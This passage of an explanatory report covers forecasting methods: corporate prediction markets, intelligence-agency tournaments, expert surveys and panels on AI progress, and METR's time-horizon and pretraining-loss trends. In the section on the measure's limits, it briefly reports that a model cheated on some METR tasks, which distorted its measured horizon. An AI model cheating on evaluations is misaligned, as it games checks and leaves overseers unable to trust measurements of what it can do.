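| Mean squared error compared with company experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8–9% lower |

A 26% reduction in mean squared error is only about a 14% reduction in the typical error, because √0.74 is about 0.86.

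The Ford result is the most impressive, because Ford already employed experts to forecast weekly sales and used their forecasts to plan production. It is also the least certain, because the comparison covered only six vehicle models over 13 weeks. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The best combination of the two still put substantial weight on the experts' forecast, so Ford would have done better to average the market's forecasts with its experts' than to replace the experts.

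The experts at Google had a less formal task. For example, an organiser would ask the manager of Gmail to divide the possible number of new users into five equally likely ranges, and the researchers took the middle of the third range as the manager's forecast. Experts who were only helping to set up a market may not have tried hard to forecast well. The same applies at Koch, where most questions were about the economy, commodity prices and politics.

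Traders in Google's internal market were too optimistic about the company, especially about deadlines. Contracts on a project finishing on time that traded at 50 cents were worth only about 25 cents on average. The bias was too small to distinguish from chance on questions about demand or product quality, and traders were too pessimistic on outside events. Members of a project's team and their friends were especially likely to bet on good outcomes. They may have wanted to impress their managers, but some of the evidence suggests they were simply in a good mood. After a 2% rise in Google's share price, contracts on good outcomes traded 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual, and the effect faded within a couple of days. Newly hired employees were also more optimistic than others.

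More experienced traders profited by betting against these errors, while unsuccessful traders tended to drop out. By the end of the period the optimism had largely disappeared. This helps a company willing to run a market for two years more than one that wants an answer about its first big project. If HSBC asked its staff whether its most important systems would have new encryption by 2031, that would be the kind of question Google's employees got most wrong. The opinions of HSBC's traders might also not be independent. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other tended to trade alike.

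Ford's second set of markets did badly. Employees bet on whether possible new features, such as an in-car vacuum cleaner, would reach a set level of interest in focus groups. Features that divided employees traded at middling prices but almost never reached the required level. Even so, Ford said in 2011 that it had decided against the vacuum cleaner and a Ford-branded bicycle carrier because of the trading.

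In a well-known example from Google, the company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for an important project, and traders kept betting that it would fail again. A senior manager told a company meeting that the "extremely harsh" betting had made them rethink the kind of candidate they wanted, and Google made the hire that quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to test whether markets affect outcomes in this way by randomly choosing which company objectives would have one, but they calculated that even Google had too few objectives to reveal any plausible effect. The evidence that internal markets improve decisions therefore consists mostly of stories like this one, and is much weaker than the evidence on their accuracy.

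### How a market can work with few traders

Koch's traders made only about nine trades per question. In an ordinary exchange, most of them would have found nobody willing to take the other side. Koch and Ford avoided this problem by using an automated market maker that follows economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. The software raises the price of a share as people buy.

Suppose a question has two outcomes, Yes and No, and each share pays $1 if its outcome happens. Let q1 be the number of Yes shares that traders hold and q2 the number of No shares. The software keeps track of

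C = b·ln(e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

and charges each trader the amount by which their purchase increases C. The sponsor chooses b, which sets how much trading it takes to move the price. The price of the next small fraction of a Yes share, which is also the market's probability, is

p = e^(q1/b) / (e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

With b = 100 and no shares sold, C is 100·ln 2, or about 69.3, and the price of a Yes share is 50 cents. A trader who buys 50 Yes shares raises C to 100·ln(e^0.5 + 1), or about 97.4, and pays the difference, about $28. The price is then 1.649/2.649, or about 62 cents. The shares cost an average of 56 cents each because the price rose during the purchase.

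If the answer is Yes, the trader receives $50, a profit of about $22. If it is No, the trader loses the $28. A trader who believes the chance is 62% expects to make about $3 from this trade and nothing from going further, so the best strategy is to move the price to exactly what they believe. In general, a trader who moves the price from p to r gains b·ln(r/p) if the event happens. In effect, traders earn money for improving on the previous forecast and lose money for making it worse.

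The sponsor covers any shortfall but knows the greatest possible loss in advance. Suppose traders buy 1,000 Yes shares, pushing the price almost to $1, and the answer is Yes. They paid about $931 and receive $1,000, so the sponsor loses about $69. Further buying cannot raise the loss above b·ln 2, or about $69.30. With ten possible outcomes instead of two, the limit is b·ln 10, or about $230. A company that uses points instead of dollars loses only points.

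A larger b makes the price harder to move but increases the sponsor's possible loss. With b = 10, the sponsor can lose no more than $7, but the same purchase of 50 shares would move the price from 50% to over 99%, so one careless trader could ruin the forecast. With b = 1,000, the sponsor could lose up to $693, and the purchase would move the price only to 51%, so a small group might never get it to where they think it should be.

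The starting price also matters. If the software opens at 50% on something everybody thinks unlikely, the first person to trade makes an easy profit, which annoys the others and rewards speed over knowledge. Organisers therefore try to start from a reasonable guess. Ford's markets on new features all opened at 50%, and early prices stayed too close to that figure. This cannot fully explain their poor results, because the errors remained even after a hundred trades.

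### Intelligence agencies

The first attempt by a government to use such a market for security questions was the Policy Analysis Market, a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to forecast geopolitical events. It was cancelled before it opened. According to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions*, the closure came in July 2003, a day after the public unveiling, because the project looked like "betting on death" and not because of any analytical failure. Critics in Congress objected to letting people bet on national security, and some thought the market could even help terrorists.

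Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, recalls that the project's defenders said real money was essential. He disagreed then and still does, citing his own experiment from that time, in which a play-money site and a real-money site predicted American football games about equally well. This does not settle the question for other subjects. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, real money does improve accuracy in markets outside sport. Koch's markets are some evidence against this, since they had no cash prizes but had the most reliable prices of the three companies. However, Koch's managers had picked the traders and cared about the results, and few organisers can rely on that.

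American intelligence agencies returned to the idea in 2010 with a market on their classified network, in which staff traded points. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on it, and that these were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Such comparisons are difficult because analysts often describe likelihood in words. Someone has to turn "probably" into a number before scoring it, so a report may score badly because of its wording rather than the analyst's judgment. Analysts cited the market in only about 10 to 20 finished reports before its funding ran out in 2020.

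From 2010 to 2015, IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, also paid several university teams to compete at forecasting world events in a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It recruited members of the public and mostly asked them for probabilities instead of having them trade. Samotin and colleagues attribute its success to training people to avoid common biases, putting them in teams, and giving extra weight to superforecasters, the participants with the best records. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of the classified market, although its volunteers had no access to classified information.

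Some people will have an excellent record by luck, but superforecasters tended to stay good. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project gave this title to roughly its top 2% each year, and that about 70% of them were still in the top 2% a year later. If only luck were involved, about 2% would have been. Some of this persistence may have come from putting superforecasters together in teams, where they could help each other. The results are strong evidence of skill on questions that ran for months, but nobody has comparable records for forecasts of technology twenty years ahead.

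The choice of questions also limits the result. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, the organisers of the IARPA tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve over ones that were more relevant to policy. That was reasonable for a research project that needed many outcomes quickly, but it gave officials less reason to read the forecasts.

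IARPA also funded SciCast, a public market on science and technology that George Mason University ran until 2015. It used Hanson's scoring rule and let forecasters link questions to state how the chance of one development depended on another. This is useful for forecasting technology, where one advance often makes others more likely, but it is harder than giving a single probability.

Britain set up a forecasting tournament without trading, the Cosmic Bazaar. It opened in April 2020, and within a year 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). The questions ranged from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to the extent of Arctic sea ice. By 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters. That year the Cosmic Bazaar and INFER, an American crowd-forecasting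 programme that supported the US government, began asking their forecasters the same questions, on subjects including biofuels, artificial intelligence and the future of the internet. INFER (2023) said that the two would compare their answers and look for early warnings. Asking separate groups the same question is an easy way to find out whether a forecast depends on who makes it, though two groups that read the same news can agree and both be wrong.

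### Markets compared with polls

The Good Judgment Project and the classified market it beat had different participants, training and rewards, so its victory does not show that asking people for probabilities works better than trading. Atanasov and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants in the IARPA tournament to a market or to a poll, in which people stated probabilities alone or in teams and received Brier scores. The participants forecast 261 events over two seasons.

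Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll answers. The team polls became more accurate than the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then adjusted the combined probability to correct its calibration. A market does some of this automatically, because the price reflects the latest trade and successful traders have more to bet with.

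The last adjustment usually means moving the average away from 50%. Suppose five people each say 70%, and each has a different piece of evidence. Their average is 70%, but somebody who had seen all five pieces would be more confident than that. One common correction replaces an average p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a is greater than 1. With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. If all five people had simply read the same article, however, 70% would be right and the correction would make the forecast worse. The organiser has to choose a by checking which value would have worked on earlier questions.

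Polls can be more accurate than markets, but unlike markets, they require a stock of similar questions that have already resolved and forecasters with a record on them. A company asking its first question about quantum computers has neither. The polls' advantage was greatest near the start of long-running questions, which is encouraging for planners, who usually want a forecast well before the event. Polls are also easier for participants, who type in a number and don't need to understand shares or prices.

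### Why so many closed

The American intelligence programmes' classified market and SciCast have both ended. INFER has become the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Ingber, in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*, reports that Cosmic Bazaar has also ended, though its work may resume at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank in London. The British government was still interested in crowd forecasting in August 2024, when the Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a software supplier. Two newer European platforms have closer links to officials. Ukrainian officials suggest questions for Glimt, a Swedish site open to the public, and in Germany the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a think tank, runs workshops with government bodies to decide what to ask. Ingber's source for much of this is the head of a company that sells such software, so the description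 of how governments use the forecasts may be too favourable.

Google's original market closed in 2011 for reasons that had little to do with its forecasts. Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* explains that its creators saw it as a trial for a public product, which needed approval from American regulators. Google lobbied for approval, but the 2008 financial crisis had made officials wary of new financial products. Engineers moved on, and nobody had made the internal market important enough to keep without a public version.

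Schwarz, who also wrote the Asterisk essay on Kalshi and Polymarket, started a second market at Google in April 2020. By late 2022, about 15,000 employees, or 8% of the company, had placed a bet, and more than a thousand traded each month. Getting them to trade on Google's main businesses took constant effort. Schwarz wrote and settled over a thousand questions, arranged prizes and spent a weekend hanging flyers in office bathrooms. The market was still running in 2026, according to Asterisk. Anthropic, the AI company, had announced an internal market by the summer of 2024.

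Low participation is a problem, but Koch's experience suggests that a small group can be enough if its members know the subject and keep trading. Managers can arrange that when they want the forecasts, but often they did not want them. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers closed or restricted a market after it had forecast trouble with a project, and one of these projects became a notorious failure. The managers may have had reasons besides vanity. They may already have known about the problem and seen no benefit in telling the whole staff, and a widely visible forecast of failure could count as inside information about the company's shares. Google avoided markets on advertising revenue for this last reason.

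Schwarz met a similar objection at Waymo, the self-driving car company, where he built a prototype to forecast safety measurements. A vice-president agreed that the prototype would help spread information between divisions, but said his division was trying to restrict that information. Intelligence agencies have this problem in an extreme form, because a market works best when people from different offices trade on the same question, and secrecy rules exist to stop those people from sharing what they know.

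To find out why American agencies made so little use of their forecasts, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals. Sixty percent cited bureaucratic problems, such as the absence of any office responsible for the forecasts or analysts' fear of having their mistakes on record. Fifty-six percent said decision-makers were not interested in numerical probabilities, and 48% said people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. One analyst who had ignored the market said, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all." Few of the complaints were about problems that better software could fix. Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use, and 8% mentioned a lack of transparency. The percentages are rough, because the researchers sorted open-ended answers into categories and many of the interviewees already had links to forecasting projects.

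The lack of interest is partly a reasonable response to the questions being forecast. One interviewee pointed out that most major foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Even when a decision clearly does depend on a forecast, the people in charge may need other things more than accuracy. Google uses forecasts to buy computers, land and power for its data centres, and an error can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the managers involved accepted that a market would make these forecasts more accurate. They turned it down because hundreds of people used the existing process, which also allocated scarce equipment within the company, and the managers' own performance depended more on making that process transparent and easy to adjust than on accuracy.

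Organisers can easily choose the wrong questions, as happened in a 2022 contest on language models at Google. Schwarz asked employees whether Google would put a language model into Gmail by spring 2023 and how large its next model would be. Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Schwarz realised that executives would rather have known what Microsoft and OpenAI were about to do. Questions about competitors also avoid much of the resistance from managers, since a forecast that a rival will succeed does not embarrass the manager of an internal project.

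Several interviewees in the intelligence study thought that a senior official asking to see the forecasts would do more to get them used than further proof of their accuracy. Sixty percent favoured a rule requiring analysts to mention a relevant crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it. This would put the forecast in a document that people already read and give decision-makers reasoning that a price alone does not provide. Others feared that analysts would treat the rule as a formality.

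## Expert surveys and panels on AI progress

Surveys and panels are the main alternative to prediction markets for forecasting AI. Researchers question a large group once in a survey, or put new questions to the same people at regular intervals on a panel. They can ask about events decades away, on which few traders would tie up money, and ask people for their reasons. But respondents usually lose little if they are wrong. Most AI researchers also have no forecasting record, so organisers cannot weight their answers by past accuracy the way the IARPA tournament's researchers did.

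### Three surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues have run three very similar surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the first, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. For the latest, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues replied. A journal published the results in October 2025, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated them as the most recent large-scale expert survey. The answers date from autumn 2023, so anyone planning with them in December 2026 is using three-year-old opinions.

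The best-known question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and colleagues define as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, to ignore tasks such as jury service where being human is an advantage in itself, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. The average can reach 50% in a year to which no respondent gave a 50% chance, as it would in 2047 if half the respondents gave a 90% chance by that year and the other half gave 10%.

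In 2022, the survey's forecast date for AI mastering every kind of work was 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 2047. Over the previous six years it had moved by only one year. The 2023 survey drew on more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinion. Oddly, forecasts for particular tasks barely moved. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. This may be partly because respondents already expected most of these tasks within about ten years, which left less room for the dates to move. Even so, if respondents had carefully worked out when AI would master each kind of work, they probably would not have moved the date for all of it 13 years earlier.

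The researchers also asked 774 of the respondents about "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. These respondents gave it a 50% chance by 2116, down from 2164 in the 2022 survey. That is 69 years later than the date for every task, even though occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The gap has exceeded 60 years in all three surveys.

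Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differed. Before answering the second question, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable (the most common category was computing and mathematics). Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have pictured employers replacing their staff, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Unlike the first question, the second did not tell them to assume that science would continue without disruption.

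Even the format of the answer had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The others gave the probability of success within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so the researchers gave them equal weight. The difference is larger than the well-known 13-year shift, but it does not explain that shift, because even 34 years is less than the combined 2022 result of 37 years.

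A planner can therefore learn more from how forecasts change between survey editions with the same wording than from any single date. The wording matters less for the early dates. Respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027 on one question and by 2037 on the other, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years at the middle of the range. A government deciding whether to prepare for very capable AI at all might care more about those early dates than about whether the middle of the range falls in this century or the next.

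### A tournament with results

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It included questions about the following few years, so it offers a better test than forecasts for 2047, which nobody can score yet. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and other risks. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

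Four of the results concerned AI. Three were on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

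| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on every question, but neither group did well. On the Olympiad question, the experts' Brier score would be (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters' (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The four failures are not necessarily independent, since misjudging how quickly language models would improve could have caused them all.

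Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Experts seem to have expected faster progress in general, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram; the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

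Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but it was still no more accurate than extending the trend. The choice of questions favored the simple rules somewhat, because many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate. The results are a good reason to compare any panel's forecast with a trend line, but the trend line may not be more accurate where progress is fast.

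So far, participants' accuracy on near-term questions has been almost uncorrelated with the size of the risks they saw by 2100. It therefore has not shown whose long-term views to trust, which the tournament's organisers had hoped it would do.

### The panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. Each month the panelists receive a new set of questions, called a wave, on subjects ranging from electricity use to the chance that AI will help solve a famous mathematical problem. They typically spend about 44 minutes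 on a wave and explain their answers in writing.

For a quantity such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates. The researchers use these to divide the panel's total uncertainty into each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts' central estimates. On average, the first accounts for 49% of the total and the second for 51%. An official who consults only one expert will therefore miss about half of the total uncertainty, even if that expert is frank about their own.

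The organisers plan to score people as questions resolve. A Brier score works for yes-or-no questions but not for quantities. One standard method for quantities penalises forecasters for the distance between each stated value and the outcome, weighted so that they expect the best score when they report what they believe. For a value that the forecaster thinks has a 75% chance of being too high, the penalty is 0.75 points per unit if the outcome is above it and 0.25 if the outcome is below. Someone who put that value at 5 hours would lose 2.25 points if the outcome was 8 hours and only 0.25 if it was 4. The larger penalty for stating too low a value gives forecasters a reason to set it high enough.

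Panels have an advantage over a series of surveys because the organisers can see whether the same people have changed their minds. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Changes in membership cannot explain these modest increases.

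Forecasts from a panel can themselves rely on extrapolating a trend. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, explains a forecast of the share of American ride-hailing trips provided by driverless taxis, which was 0.27% at the end of 2024. Mayland checked how the organisers had calculated that figure, decided that a doubling every year was a reasonable starting point, and then imagined being wrong in each direction. Mayland's final forecasts were 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, which are almost exactly three and six doublings. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland guessed that the experts had assumed driverless cars would spread as fast as AI improves and had given less thought to regulators and factories.

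### A share reported as a probability

One of LEAP's first questions shows how easily a careful organiser can misread the answers. The researchers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Because no measurement could decide which scenario had come true, the researchers planned to ask the panel in 2030 which one matched best. They asked panelists to predict what percentage of their fellow members would choose each scenario in that vote.

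On average, the experts predicted that the rapid scenario would get 23% of the votes. In the first version of the paper, released on November 10, 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world most closely matching that scenario. But a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panelist is certain that progress will be middling and that 23% of the panel will still call it rapid. They should answer 23%, even though they see no chance of the rapid scenario getting the most votes. Another panelist sees a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone votes "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. Their expected share is also 23%, which here equals the probability. If they gave the single most likely share instead, they would answer zero.

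After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the wording in early December. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The figure is still informative, but it mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about how other people will judge it, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. The organisers avoided this problem in a later question by asking for the probability that more than half the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists.

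The same critics disliked the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less had no lower option. One of the researchers replied that "best match" covers such cases. That is true of the vote, but people offered three points on a scale may still assume the middle one is normal.

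### Forecasting METR's time horizon

The research organisation METR provides a more objective quantity to forecast. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers introduced the time horizon, which measures AI by the length of task it can complete, in human working time. They pay skilled people to do software tasks, record how long each takes, and then have an AI system attempt the same tasks. A fitted curve relates its chance of success to the human time. One way to write the curve is

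p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 1, for example, the system should succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a person three hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can work alone for two hours, or that it can do whatever a professional does in two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. The human times come from capable people new to the task, who take longer than employees who know the project well. Even among tasks near its own horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had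 mixed results on the rest.

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP's organisers asked respondents to predict the longest 80% horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The record had more than doubled in under three weeks, which was most of the increase that the experts expected by the end of the year.

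Comparing these answers with METR's trend suggests that the panel went wrong by forecasting as if the faster growth of the previous two years would not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts METR's old estimate of the doubling time at seven months and recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. About 8.4 months remained in the year when the survey opened. At the old rate, 1.5 hours would grow to 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7), or about 3.4 hours, which matches the experts' median. At the recent rate, it would grow to about 7.5 hours. The panelists may have reached their answers in some other way.

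Their longer forecast was even more cautious. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Even at the old rate, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to eight in about 17 months, or by September 2027. Growing from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight at the end of 2030 implies a doubling time of more than three years. There were reasonable grounds to expect a slowdown. The LessWrong post predicted one in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. But forecasters had badly underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament, so experts needed a strong reason to expect growth to slow that much.

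People who knew the data best made a similar error. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast the 50% horizon for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that METR had already measured about 12 hours by early March, and that she considered her forecast much too conservative. A trader in her position could have changed her probability the same day. LEAP's organisers ask new questions every month but had no reason to repeat this one immediately, so their published medians were out of date almost as soon as they collected them.

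### How good is the measuring stick?

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, AI could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of these tasks was still doubling roughly every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not arrived. The working-week figure does not directly settle LEAP's question, which concerns an 80% success rate, and METR had also added longer and more open-ended tasks. However, even at the old seven-month doubling time, the 80% horizon would grow from 3.1 hours in May to nearly seven by the end of December, so the panel's medians look very likely to be too low.

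The same update gives some support to doubts about how well the measure reflects ordinary work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers asked AI models to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A company can take the trend fairly literally if it wants to automate programming, but should give it much less weight if it wants to automate decisions about which products to build.

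METR's time-horizon measure has problems even within software. *METR Benchmarking*, by Metavert, reports that only 5 of METR's 228 earlier tasks take people 16 hours or more, so a few lucky successes could change a strong model's score a great deal. The 95% range around Cotra's figure of 12 hours ran from about 5 to 66 hours. In June 2026 METR could not produce a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if METR left those attempts out, and over 270 if cheating counted as success. Contracts and panel questions based on this measure need resolution criteria that cover such cases.

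*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 3.1 hours could be anything from 1.3 to 7.1 hours. The trend is therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of whether it has passed a particular number of hours, which was the subject of LEAP's question.

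The other, Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), challenges the idea that each doubling is an equal step. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. A small improvement can therefore quickly raise a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, whereas going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, requires much more progress. Some of the past growth in horizons was thus easier than it looked. This can't explain the growth in 2026, however, because the leading models had long since passed 30 minutes, and longer tasks do get harder at a fairly steady rate.

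### When the trend itself changes

The time-horizon trend had already sped up once, from a doubling every seven months to one every three or four. Part of the change came when METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that this slightly altered what it was measuring. But other measures also show an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of the four metrics Epoch examined showed no acceleration. That metric gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers had not been training them for.

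A sharper break appeared in November 2026 in data from an earlier stage of development. During pretraining, an AI model learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token, in a huge collection of documents. Developers measure its success by its loss:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next. If it gave each of them a 50% chance, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Better predictions mean a lower loss. Many people call this log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

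*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's loss figures for models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures, meeting in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterward, or 7.1 times as fast. An analyst who extended the first line in February would have expected a fall of about 0.017 over the next nine months, while the second line gives about 0.12.

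A careful forecaster would have put a margin of error around that first trend line, but it would probably have been too narrow. Farmer and Lafond's method, for example, bases the margin on how far past results departed from the trend, so after a long steady period it gives a narrow range even if the process behind the trend is about to change.

The size of the break is uncertain because there are only thirteen models, Cotra and Denain could place the break only after seeing the data, and OpenAI admits that its test text is small. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) also relays a concern that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which could distort the comparison. Mowshowitz still thinks the improvement is probably real.

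Pretraining loss also captures only part of AI progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while time horizons grew enormously. In 2026, by contrast, the loss broke from its trend while two broader indices of AI capability stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers.

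How a forecaster should project the loss depends on why it began to fall faster. A LessWrong commenter argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all the delayed research at once. If so, the company was catching up, and the loss should fall more slowly again when the backlog runs out. AI may also be speeding up the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Even these forecasters, who had expected unusually fast progress, were surprised. If AI is the main cause at OpenAI too, the loss could fall even faster as the models improve. Extending the 2026 line for another two years would fit neither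 explanation well.

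## Forecasts of AI solving the Millennium Prize problems

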